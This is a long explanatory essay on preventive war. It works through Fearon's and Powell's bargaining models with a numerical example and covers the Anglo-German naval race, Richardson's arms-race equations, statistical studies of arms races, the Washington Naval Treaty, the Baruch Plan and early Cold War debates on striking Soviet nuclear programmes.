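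Some prizes, such as a throne, can't be divided. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) showed that this alone doesn't explain why states fight over them. Two states could draw lots for the throne instead of fighting, with the same odds that a war would give them. But they can't rely on the draw, because the loser could refuse to accept the result.

Fearon finds two main reasons rational governments can fail to reach a deal that would avoid war. They may misjudge each other, because each knows its own strength better than its enemy does and has reason to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, for example, Japan could not have convinced Russia of its strength without risking its plan of attack. Or they may recognize a possible deal but know that one of them would break it. Fearon attributes preventive war to this fear of a broken promise, which can arise even when both governments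 agree about who is stronger.

### A two-period example

Suppose states A and B are bargaining over a prize, such as the revenue of a province, that is worth 1 today and 1 again tomorrow. "Tomorrow" might be five years away. B is developing a weapon that will be ready by then. A would win a war today with probability 0.7, but a war tomorrow with probability only 0.2. The winner keeps the prize from then on. Either war would cost A a tenth of one period's prize.

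If A goes to war today, it has a 0.7 chance of winning the prize in both periods and loses 0.1 once from the fighting, so its expected payoff is 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3.

To avoid an attack, B can offer A the whole prize today, which is worth 1. Tomorrow B will be stronger and, as in Fearon's model, will set the terms. If A fought then, it could expect 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so B will leave it 0.1 and take the other 0.9. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 to A, which is less than the 1.3 it can expect from attacking, so A attacks.

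If B also loses 0.1 by fighting, war is worth 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5 to B. An agreement to give A 0.7 of the prize in each period would be worth 1.4 to A and 0.6 to B, so both would prefer it to war. But A knows that tomorrow B could cut A's share from 0.7 to 0.1 without provoking a fight. War can therefore happen even if B isn't unusually greedy or hostile and A doesn't expect B to attack it tomorrow. In Fearon's words, the declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept".

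If A's cost of war rises to 0.5, war today is worth only 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9 to A. Tomorrow A would lose more by fighting than it could expect to win, so B will leave it nothing, and peace is worth at most the 1.0 that B can offer today. Because B can offer more than war is worth, A holds back, even though it expects to end up with nothing. A switches from attacking to holding back at a cost of 0.4, where war and peace are worth the same.

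The size of the shift matters as much as the cost. With the cost back at 0.1, suppose A's chance of winning falls only to 0.5. A can then count on 0.4 tomorrow, so peace could be worth as much as 1.4 to it, and B can offer enough to prevent an attack. Speed also matters, because B can compensate A for a slow decline a little at a time. Powell's general condition is that bargaining fails when the shift in power within one period exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides would save by not fighting. He applies this to a version of Fearon's model in which war destroys part of the prize and states care almost as much about the future as about the present. A drop of just over 11 percentage points in a state's chance of winning is enough to make it attack if war destroys a tenth of the prize, but no drop is enough if war destroys half.

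The example depends on B naming the terms tomorrow. If A could name them, it would offer B only what B would get from fighting, 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and keep 0.3. Peace would then be worth up to 1.3 to A, exactly as much as war. Powell's condition is stricter than Fearon's because it allows for this possibility, and the example falls exactly on the boundary of Powell's condition. If war were any less destructive for both sides, A would attack no matter who named the terms.

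B's best way to avoid an attack is to give up some of its future strength. Fearon points to the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory was supposed to let its rivals gain some too. For a weapons programme, this would mean stopping work in a way that A could check, which is difficult when the work is easy to hide. Ceding territory may not work either. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, argue that if a weapon would greatly change the balance of power, the transfers needed to offset it would soon threaten the existence of the state making them.

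Powell also describes a different motive, which is to avoid the cost of long-term deterrence. A state may be able to deter a newly armed rival, but only by paying for larger forces year after year. If it expects this to cost more than a war to remove the threat, it may prefer war.

### Attacking a programme that may not exist

In the example, A knows that the weapon is coming, but governments usually have to infer this from incomplete intelligence, and the rival may be hiding the evidence. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) starts from the observation that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a decision to invest in arms, not from economic growth. If A could observe B's decision to arm perfectly, B would gain nothing by arming, because A would attack before the weapon was ready. B would therefore not arm, and peace would hold.

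The outcome changes if B can hide its work. If A never attacked without proof, B would be tempted to build in secret and reveal the weapon once it was finished. But if A always attacked on suspicion, B would gain nothing by building, and A would be attacking a state with no programme. Neither policy can last once B expects it. In the model's equilibrium, B builds with some probability, and A sometimes attacks when it has seen no evidence of a programme. This requires only that neither government can be sure what the other will do, not that either chooses at random.

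A false alarm occurs when state A attacks its rival, B, even though B is not building the weapon, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. A can also make the opposite mistake, holding back because it hasn't detected B's secret program and learning of the weapon only once it is finished.

In an appendix, Debs and Monteiro prove that when a state becomes better at detecting a rival's weapons programmes, the probability of war falls, and so does the share of wars that are mistaken. This is a good argument for inspections, including those that find nothing. An innocent government also benefits from them, because it has no other convincing way to show that it isn't building the weapon.

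### Guessing how close the rival is

Sometimes everyone knows that a rival has a weapons programme, but not when it will succeed. In Bas and Coe's 2012 model, the weapon may arrive in any period, with a probability that depends on factors such as the rival's technical skill and spying. The other state must decide whether to attack based on the shift in power it expects, which may differ from the one that occurs.

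To show this in the two-period example, suppose the weapon might not arrive by tomorrow, and that A's chance of winning stays at 0.7 if it doesn't. A can then count on 0.1 tomorrow if the weapon arrives and 0.6 if it doesn't. War is still worth 1.3, which is better than the best possible peace once the probability of arrival passes 0.6. If A puts that probability at 0.8, it attacks, although one time in five the weapon would not have arrived by tomorrow. If A puts it at 0.4, it waits, and two times in five it faces a finished weapon. Either error could later look like an intelligence failure, even though A's estimate was accurate and it made the best choice available.

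Bas and Coe find that war is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, likely and lasting. One of their cases is the Musket Wars of early nineteenth-century New Zealand, in which Maori tribes that had just obtained guns tried to destroy or enslave tribes that had none. They argue that the motive was preventive. Guns came from European ships, and a tribe could not predict where the next ship would land or stop its neighbours from trading with it. A tribe that got guns first therefore had reason to attack before its rivals got them too.

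In the model, war can also break out before either side has the weapon. Fearon's declining state expects an unpleasant peace because power keeps shifting in one direction. In Bas and Coe's model, either side may get the weapon first, so states may also fear a later war, which makes an early one more attractive. They would expect Israel's nuclear programme to have played a part in the origins of the 1967 war, the standard example of a pre-emptive strike, though they acknowledge that the historical work supporting this is controversial.

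Bas and Coe's later model, in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), lets a weapons programme advance over time while a rival state observes its progress imperfectly. Unless the two reach a deal, the observer waits to attack until the weapon seems imminent. Waiting is sensible because many programmes stall by themselves, but it makes the observer depend on noticing the last steps. It may miss them and be surprised by the weapon, or wrongly believe they have happened and start a mistaken war. Bas and Coe prove that once the weapon exists, the observer offers its owner better terms and there is no war. The shift in power has already happened, so peace no longer depends on a promise not to exploit the weapon.

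Timing also affects whether states reach a deal. In further work on non-proliferation agreements, Bas and Coe find that states are most likely to reach one when a programme is rudimentary or seems close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, and the threat behind it is immediate conflict instead of sanctions. A state that expects a generous late offer will turn down an early one and keep building, so a willingness to bargain at the last minute can encourage the work that the deal is meant to stop.

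Better intelligence does not always make war less likely. Powell notes that Britain grew more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it learned that no concession it could accept would satisfy Hitler. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Bas and Coe warn that improved intelligence, sabotage and missile defence may discourage some states from seeking nuclear weapons while encouraging others. Debs and Monteiro's result is most reassuring when the main doubt is whether a programme exists.

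### Objections to the model

States often accept decline without going to war, as Britain did when the United States overtook it around 1900. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but the political scientist Jack Levy, whom Fearon cites, argues that preventive concerns alone rarely cause a war. Both could be right, because Taylor considered only wars, and most declines don't lead to one. Even when discussing Germany in 1914, Fearon says only that fear of decline made its leaders more willing to risk war.

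The model allows for peaceful decline if the power shift is slow, if war is too costly, or if the rising state doesn't want what the declining one has, in which case A can expect much more than 0.1 tomorrow. But nobody can observe these numbers directly, so if a state stays at peace, one can always say that its costs must have been high. *War Is in the Error Term* goes further and argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

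Governments also have to estimate how much a new weapon will shift the balance of power. In Bas and Coe's 2012 model, the two sides may not know when the weapon will arrive, but they know exactly how much it will change the odds. Real governments don't, especially when nobody has used the weapon before. AI raises the same difficulty, and *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash 2025) applies similar ideas to it. If A believes its chance of winning will fall to 0.2 when it would really fall to 0.5, it will attack, although with a correct estimate it would have accepted concessions from B instead. B can insist that the weapon is weaker than A fears, but B would say that even if it were untrue. In Fearon's account, rational leaders should correct such mistakes as a crisis unfolds, but he admits that he knows of no clear case in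 which leaders lowered their estimate of winning because the other side stood firm.

Domestic politics can lead a state into a war that isn't worth its cost to the country as a whole. Fearon treats each state as a single decision-maker and sets aside, as important but outside his subject, leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while others suffer its costs. In the example, a country facing a cost of 0.5 should hold back, but a ruler who personally bears only 0.1 of it will attack. Powell also describes factions at home that fight over who gets what and can't trust one another to keep a bargain. The result may be a foreign war that a united country would have avoided.

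Alliances can change nearly every number in the model. An ally that will fight for B might lower A's chance of winning today from 0.7 to 0.5. War would then be worth 0.9 to A, while peace could still be worth up to 1.1. An ally that will protect A tomorrow gives A less reason to fear the weapon, and one strong enough to hold B to its promises would solve the commitment problem. But B's ally might also help B finish the weapon sooner, giving A more reason to attack now.

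The model is also limited to wars that settle the dispute permanently. An air raid on a reactor or laboratory is much less destructive than such a war, but B can rebuild. Bas and Coe considered adding limited attacks to their 2012 model but left them out for simplicity, arguing that states would launch them for the same reasons as a full war. A state's choice between the two would depend on how destructive a raid was, how likely it was to succeed, and how often it would have to be repeated.

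## Do arms races end in war?

Some arms races have ended in war and others have not, and it is hard to tell whether the weapons caused the wars. Racing is the main alternative to attacking a rival that is growing stronger. Britain chose to race Germany before 1914, and people cite that naval race more often than any other as proof that arms races end badly. Early in 1914 the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, warned that excessive spending on armaments "must lead to a catastrophe", according to 1914-1918-Online's *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy* (2014). War came within months, but Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, concludes that the naval race did not cause the decision to fight.

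### The Anglo-German naval race

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's naval office from 1897, wanted two capital ships (battleships and the largest cruisers) for every three that Britain had. Such a fleet would probably lose a war against the whole Royal Navy, but it might do enough damage to leave Britain exposed to France and Russia. Tirpitz reasoned that Britain would rather make concessions to Germany than take that risk. The fleet law of 1898 provided for 19 battleships, and the law of 1900 raised the number to 38, according to History of War's *German Battleship Classes of the First World War*. The laws fixed the size of the fleet years ahead, so the German parliament could not easily cut it in the annual budget.

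Britain took note but did not build mainly against Germany until after 1906, since it still worried more about France and Russia. In February 1906 it launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which had ten 12-inch guns where earlier battleships usually had four, and steam turbines that made it faster. The new design made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. Sandhaus points out in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that this wiped out Britain's advantage. Britain had far more old battleships than Germany but only a short head start in dreadnoughts. Britain still had reason to build the ship, because the United States and Japan were already working on similar ones and it would have lost more by coming second.

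Germany added dreadnoughts to its programme and in 1908 raised its building rate from three a year to four. The table shows how many dreadnoughts each country ordered, including battlecruisers, a fast, lightly armoured type. It leaves out ships that British colonies and dominions paid for.

| Financial year | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1905–06 | 4 | 0 |
| 1906–07 | 3 | 2 |
| 1907–08 | 3 | 3 |
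| 1908–09 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909–10 | 8 | 4 |
| 1910–11 | 5 | 4 |
| 1911–12 | 5 | 4 |
| 1912–13 | 4 | 2 |
| 1913–14 | 5 | 3 |

By early 1909 Britain had ordered twelve dreadnoughts and Germany nine, and British ministers suspected that Germany was building faster than it admitted. The British naval attaché in Berlin had reported an extra battleship. In fact a shipyard in Danzig had asked for an early contract to avoid laying off workers. The Conservative opposition took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and the Liberal government, which had hoped to spend the money on welfare, ordered eight.

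Spending followed the same course. In 1905–06 Britain spent £11.4 million on new warships and their guns and Germany spent £4.7 million, according to figures the navy minister, Reginald McKenna, gave parliament (Hansard, 1911). By 1908–09 the gap had nearly closed, with Britain spending £8.5 million and Germany £7.8 million. Both countries then increased spending steeply, to £11.1 million and £10.2 million in 1909–10 and to £14.7 million and £11.4 million the year after. Eight days before giving these figures, McKenna had warned that foreign budgets were laid out differently and that such comparisons could be materially wrong (Hansard, 1911).

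In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to look for a settlement. Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a future European war. Britain wanted fewer German ships but, since it was already winning the race, saw no reason to give up its freedom to help France in return. Bönker thinks the talks had no chance of success, because Tirpitz could veto any compromise and Britain wanted only a cheaper way to keep a clear lead.

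Germany lost the race because it could not raise enough money. It had to pay for the largest army in western Europe as well as the fleet, its national debt had doubled between 1900 and 1908, and its parliament resisted new taxes. Britain raised taxes in the "People's Budget" of 1909, which caused a constitutional crisis with the House of Lords. From 1912 Germany gave priority to its army, because Russia was rearming. When war broke out, Bönker writes, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts in service or under construction and Germany had 26, or 58 percent of the British total instead of the 67 percent Tirpitz had aimed for.

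### Fear of a second Copenhagen

A growing fleet passes through what Tirpitz called the danger zone, when it is large enough to alarm its rival but too small to defend itself. Many Germans expected Britain to do at Kiel, their main Baltic naval base, what it had done at Copenhagen in September 1807. A British force had bombarded the capital of neutral Denmark and carried off the Danish fleet so that Napoleon could not use it. *The Copenhagen Complex* (Steinberg 1966) examines this German fear.

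The fear had some basis. In late 1904 Admiral Sir John Fisher, the new professional head of the Royal Navy, suggested to King Edward VII that Britain seize the German fleet at Kiel. The king is supposed to have answered, "My God, Fisher, you must be mad." The only source for those words is a journalist who heard the story from Fisher, but a letter from Fisher's minister confirms that Fisher made the proposal. The Admiralty's records contain no plan for such a raid. Fisher may have wanted the talk to reach Berlin and frighten the Germans into caution. Newspapers close to him were calling for an attack at the same time.

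The talk reached Berlin. The German chancellor told the British ambassador that many Germans believed a British attack was coming, and he wrote privately that the kaiser and responsible military men had believed it too. The kaiser ordered his staffs to plan to seize Denmark if war broke out, to keep British ships out of the Baltic. He overruled the army's chief of staff, who wanted the troops elsewhere. In February 1905 a junior British minister set off a second alarm by saying in a speech that the navy would strike before the other side had read of the declaration of war.

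If Fisher meant to deter Germany, he had mixed success. He frightened the Germans, but they kept building, and the threat to their fleet made it easy to win voters' support for it. By 1909 Germany suspected Britain of planning a sudden attack, and Britain suspected Germany of building ships in secret. Britain never attacked, although the bargaining model of preventive war predicts that a stronger power facing a growing rival will do so. The most likely reason is that Britain could afford to outbuild Germany, so the shift in power it feared never happened.

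### Russia's rearmament and the war of 1914

The stronger case that Germany had a preventive motive in 1914 concerns Russia's army. Russia rebuilt its forces after losing to Japan in 1905. Its "Great Programme", due for completion in 1917, would add several hundred thousand men to the peacetime army, and French loans paid for railways that could carry them to the German border. Germany's war plan depended on defeating France in about six weeks, while Russia was still assembling its forces, so the plan would fail if Russia mobilised faster.

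German leaders worried about Russia's growing strength. In December 1912 Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff, told the kaiser at a meeting of military leaders that war was unavoidable and the sooner it came the better. Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign minister, later recalled that Moltke had urged him in the spring of 1914 to bring about a preventive war, because Russia would finish arming within two or three years. In July 1914 the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, spoke gloomily of Russia's growth to his aide Kurt Riezler, who recorded it in his diary. After the heir to Austria-Hungary's throne was murdered in Sarajevo, Bethmann encouraged Austria to attack Serbia, knowing that Russia might intervene. On this reading, he hoped Russia would back down but preferred a war in 1914 to one in 1917.

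Historians dispute nearly every step of this. Fritz Fischer, whose books of the 1960s put most of the blame on Germany, accepted that its leaders wanted to fight before their enemies grew too strong, but he denied that fear drove them. He thought they wanted to dominate Europe, and that their talk of prevention made conquest sound like defence. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spreads the responsibility among all the powers and attributes the war to misjudgements by many governments. Fischer and John Röhl saw the meeting of 1912 as a decisive step towards war, but an admiral who was there noted in his diary that the result was almost nil. Much of the best evidence is late or doubtful. Jagow wrote after the defeat, and scholars have questioned whether Riezler rewrote his entries for July 1914.

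Germany's leaders let the best moment to fight pass in 1905, when Russia had lost its fleet and was in the middle of a revolution. Fear of decline does not explain the war without the crisis in the Balkans, but it is hard to dismiss as an excuse because several German leaders expressed it independently. Bönker thinks the naval race also played a part, because Germany's defeat in it fed the elite's panic about losing their place as a world power. He considers that panic a necessary condition of the risks that Germany took in July 1914.

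### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who had driven an ambulance in the First World War, tried to describe arms races mathematically. Let *x* be one state's yearly military spending and *y* its rival's. In Richardson's model, they change each year as follows:

change in *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

change in *y* = *mx* − *by* + *h*

The numbers *k* and *m* measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's spending, and *a* and *b* measure how much the burden of each state's own spending holds it back. The numbers *g* and *h*, which Richardson called grievances, stand for ambitions and resentments that would lead a state to arm even if its rival had no weapons. They can be negative if the two states are on good terms.

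In a hypothetical case, two identical states each spend £30 million and have a grievance term of 10. Each reacts weakly to the other's spending (*k* = *m* = 0.2) and is restrained more strongly by the cost of its own (*a* = *b* = 0.4). In the first year each raises its spending by 0.2 × 30 − 0.4 × 30 + 10 = 4, to £34 million. The increases then shrink by a fifth each year, to 3.2 and then 2.56, and spending levels off at £50 million, where the pressure to arm and the burden of cost cancel out.

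If the two numbers are swapped, each state reacts strongly to the other (0.4) and is restrained only weakly by cost (0.2). Each state's spending then rises by 0.4 × 30 − 0.2 × 30 + 10 = £16 million in the first year, £19.2 million in the second and £23.04 million in the third. After three years each state is spending £88 million, and the increases are still growing by a fifth a year. In general, the race settles down if *ab* is greater than *km* and runs away if it is smaller. Grievances don't affect whether a race is stable, but they affect the level at which a stable race settles.

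A runaway race can also go downwards. This can happen with the second pair of numbers if the grievance term is −10, for two states that are fairly friendly. If each spends £60 million, the change is 24 − 12 − 10 = +2, and spending rises faster and faster. If each spends £40 million, the change is 16 − 8 − 10 = −2, and both go on cutting faster and faster. The same two states may therefore race or disarm depending on how much they spend at the start, which is the best argument for an agreed cut to come out of the model.

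Richardson tested this on the two continental alliances before 1914, France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Their combined military budgets rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, with yearly increases of £5.6 million, £10.1 million, £23.8 million and £50.3 million. The increases lie close to a straight line when plotted against total spending, as expected in a runaway race. But there are only four data points, and Richardson left out Britain. The Anglo-German naval race doesn't fit the runaway pattern well, since Germany slowed down when the cost became a strain.

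Richardson's equations don't include war. Spending can't rise forever, but a race may stop because one side runs out of money or gives up. The equations also leave out strategy. Richardson said they described what people would do "if they did not stop to think", but governments sometimes consider how a rival will respond. Tirpitz, for example, built up the German navy because he expected Britain to give way, and Britain built more ships to show that it wouldn't.

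### Counting races and wars

The political scientist Michael Wallace made the first well-known statistical test in *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979). He took 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965 and estimated how fast each side's military spending had been growing beforehand. He multiplied the two rates and counted any product above a set threshold as an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 (82 percent) ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71 (4 percent).

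Few findings about war are that strong, and critics soon found reasons to doubt it. Wallace had split large wars into pairs of states, so each world war entered his data many times over, as if Germany's war with Britain and its war with France were unrelated events. By multiplying the rates, he could also count a race when one side was arming very fast and the other hardly at all. Paul Diehl corrected for both in 1983. He merged the disputes that belonged together and counted a mutual build-up only if each side's spending had grown by an average of at least 8 percent a year over the previous three years. This left 86 disputes:

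| | Disputes | Wars | Share ending in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace, after an arms race | 28 | 23 | 82% |
| Wallace, no arms race | 71 | 3 | 4% |
| Diehl, after a mutual build-up | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| Diehl, no mutual build-up | 74 | 10 | 14% |

Diehl found no significant link between arms races and war, and most wars in his data began without a build-up on both sides. But only three wars followed such a build-up, so one fewer would have lowered the share of build-ups that ended in war to 17 percent, and one more would have raised it to 33 percent. His data can't rule out a moderate effect, but they make the enormous effect Wallace found very hard to believe.

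In 1997, Susan Sample tried to settle the argument by examining great-power disputes up to 1993. Disputes that followed a mutual military build-up were significantly more likely to escalate, even when she used Diehl's measure of a build-up. Some of these disputes ended peacefully but led to war between the same states within a few years. The Munich crisis of 1938, for example, counts as a peaceful outcome if taken alone, but Britain and Germany were at war a year later. The main exceptions to Sample's pattern came after 1945. Nuclear weapons are the obvious explanation, so the older cases may not apply to nuclear powers.

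All three studies began with disputes, so they could not detect a race that deterred a dispute from arising, as supporters of racing hope. In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005), Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison first identified arms races between pairs of states that regarded each other as rivals, then checked whether disputes or wars followed. They found that races made both more likely, and saw no sign that races deterred either. This is the best designed of the four studies, and its result counts against the idea that a state can make itself safe by racing.

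The link between arms races and war still doesn't show that the weapons caused the wars. Governments arm when they expect a war, and if they are often right, races will precede wars even if building weapons has no effect of its own. Comparing rivals only with other rivals removes part of the problem, since all of them are hostile to some degree. But rivals that have started to race have probably also had a few years of unusually bad relations, and no list of rivalries fully records that. Churchill Archives Centre says there is no way to decide precisely whether the Anglo-German race made war more likely, and notes that relations were calmer by 1913–14. Refusing to race can be dangerous too. Many historians think that Britain's slow rearmament in the 1930s encouraged Hitler.

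### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began another battleship race, which they ended by treaty. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three navies scrap 66 ships, built or under construction. According to CNAS, one of the signatories' main motives was to avoid a costly race. The Japanese navy took nearly a third of its government's budget, and Britain was deep in debt. The United States could have outbuilt both, but Congress did not want to pay for it.

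The treaty of February 1922 allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. It halted new battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and capped later ones at 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. It also limited aircraft carriers. Japan had asked for 70 percent of the American total but settled for 60, which American codebreakers knew it would accept because they were reading its telegrams. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to fortify most of their islands in the western Pacific, so Japan would remain stronger in its own waters than the ratio suggests.

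The Washington conference succeeded where Haldane had failed partly because the United States, the strongest builder in 1921, offered to stop, giving up a lead it could have had. Britain had wanted to keep its lead in 1912. The conference also dealt with some of the disputes behind the naval race. It replaced Britain's alliance with Japan, which worried the Americans, with a looser pact, and the powers promised to respect China's territory.

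The treaty capped cruisers at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. Navies promptly began building cruisers to those maximums. The United States and Britain tried to set the missing limits at Geneva in 1927 but failed, because they could not agree on gun sizes or on how many large cruisers each could have. Ford (2021), in *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021*, notes the irony that each country's demands came partly from its fear of Japan. The two countries compromised in the London treaty of 1930, which limited all three classes for Britain, the United States and Japan.

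Many Japanese officers had resented the ratio from the start, and the London treaty made them angrier. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936. The limits lapsed at the end of that year. In 1937 Japan began the *Yamato*, a battleship of well over 60,000 tons. Italy, which had invaded Ethiopia, refused to sign a new treaty in 1936. Ford observes that the remaining arms limits applied only among powers that no longer particularly feared one another, while the countries they did fear could build without restriction.

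## Why did the first nuclear powers not attack their rivals' bomb programmes?

The United States considered attacking the Soviet nuclear programme in the 1940s and the Chinese one in the 1960s, and the Soviet Union hinted in 1969 that it might bomb China's. In each case the stronger power held back, mainly because it expected a raid to start a long war. By 1964 American officials had also concluded that they could deter a nuclear China. The United States had first responded to the prospect of a Soviet bomb by proposing a treaty that, unlike the naval treaty of 1922, threatened violators with punishment.

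### The Baruch Plan

The offer grew out of a report that Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal submitted to the State Department in March 1946. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who drafted it. They proposed that a UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority, own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb, because they thought inspecting national plants would not be enough. The agency would spread the plants among several countries, so that no state would gain a great advantage by seizing those on its own soil if the scheme collapsed. The consultants also hoped to "denature" reactor fuel so that nobody could use it in a weapon, but this is not technically possible.

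Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the report relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the plan, changed that. On 14 June 1946 he told a UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). His version promised "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, which no member of the Security Council could veto. A recent draft treaty on superintelligence also backs a ban with force.

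The plan's order of concessions favoured the United States. The Soviet Union would first open its territory to a survey of its resources. Governments would then hand over dangerous plants in stages. The United States would give up its bombs last and could keep making more for most of that time. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Under the plan, it would give up both before the Americans decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a hidden American veto.

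Five days after Baruch's speech, Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet plan that reversed Baruch's order. States would ban atomic weapons first and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain.

The United States refused to give up its bombs before it knew whether the Soviet Union was building any. It had sent most of its soldiers home and counted on the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe. The Soviet government feared that inspectors would find its plants and make them easier to attack, and it expected the United States to control any UN agency in practice. Stalin had fully committed to building a bomb after August 1945, and historians doubt that he would have accepted any form of international control.

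Baruch made the veto his main issue, although it probably mattered little. As Wallace argued, once states had ratified the treaty, nothing would stop them from going to war against a violator. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the vote had no effect without Soviet consent.

Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would not have saved the Baruch Plan. Their main reason is a trade-off between transparency and security. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have seemed to the Soviet Union like a threat to its survival. The staging of the plan also created a commitment problem, because whichever side disclosed or disarmed first would have had only the other's promise to do the same later.

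Zaidi and Dafoe also draw some more hopeful lessons. A shock on the scale of Hiroshima can turn a radical scheme into official policy, and even hard-headed officials may support it. But such support is weak. Many American officials worried little about an arms race because they expected to stay ahead, and much of the public believed that the bomb depended on a single "atomic secret" that the country could keep. Truman picked Baruch largely to please Congress and soon regretted it. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is only one case, with much less evidence from the Soviet side. Part of the 1946 scheme survived. In an extract in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, Rosenthal and Stern trace the early-warning inspections of today's International Atomic Energy Agency to the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

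### The American debate on preventive war

Some Americans wanted to use force while only their country had the bomb. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote that a realistic country would destroy any unfriendly state's capacity to make atomic weapons before that state became a threat. Several air force generals held similar views. According to the military historian Gentile, leaders were often cryptic about striking first because it went against a powerful American ideal. Writers could be blunter, as when the military analyst George Eliot proposed in *If Russia Strikes* (1949) that the United States threaten to drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan.

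The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, well known as a pacifist, also wanted to threaten war. One listener recalled him arguing in a speech that a war between the United States and the Soviet Union was bound to come, and that the United States could prevent a far worse one only by launching a nuclear attack before the Soviet Union had the bomb. Russell told the press at the time that he had urged only a clear readiness to use force, not immediate war. In a 1959 BBC interview he said that he had wanted great pressure on the Soviet Union to accept Baruch's proposal, and had thought that war might be necessary if it kept refusing, though he had expected it to give way.

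By his own account, Russell was recommending compellence. But the threat would have worked only if Soviet leaders believed it. If they had defied it, the United States would have had to back down or start the war that he hoped to avoid.

The United States was poorly equipped to attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, it had 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and had trouble assembling and delivering them. Planners struggled to choose targets because they knew little about where Soviet plants were. In May 1949 a committee under the air force general Hubert Harmon estimated that an atomic offensive against seventy Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people. The committee did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing quickly into western Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe roughly estimate that Soviet troops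 would have occupied Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year.

American leaders also thought they had time. One war plan assumed that their nuclear monopoly would probably last until 1956. Groves compared American industry to an automobile and Soviet industry to an oxcart. Many officials saw no need for a programme to detect Soviet tests. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

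Talk of preventive war increased after the American nuclear monopoly ended. In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The State Department disowned the speech. The air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic plants in a week if he got the order. Truman said on the radio that Americans did not believe in preventive war.

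The US government considered preventive war in NSC-68, the secret strategy paper of April 1950. Paul Nitze, who led the drafting, thought war considerably more likely than it had been the previous autumn, according to the chapter on NSC-68 in *America's Cold Warrior*. The paper nonetheless rejected preventive war, chiefly because a first strike would not make the Kremlin surrender and would leave it able to dominate most of Europe and Asia. It added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and that allies would doubt its justice, which would make it hard to build a decent order afterwards. It recommended a rapid military build-up instead. It still allowed for pre-emption, saying that the United States should, if it could, strike before a Soviet attack landed.

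The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) that worry about a shrinking nuclear lead shaped American strategy from 1949 to 1954, and that preventive-war thinking was surprisingly common inside the government. In his account, the shifting balance also affected how much risk the United States would take elsewhere. It avoided widening the Korean War in late 1950, when it felt weak, but was more willing to widen it in 1953, after the build-up.

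By September 1953 the United States had more than a thousand bombs, so a shortage of weapons no longer explained its restraint. That month, a few weeks after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state about the cost of staying ahead. He feared that if the contest went on indefinitely, it might lead to war or to dictatorship at home, and that Americans might then have to ask whether they owed it to future generations to start a war at the best moment. Powell describes this motive, in which a state fights because it expects deterrence to be a greater burden than war.

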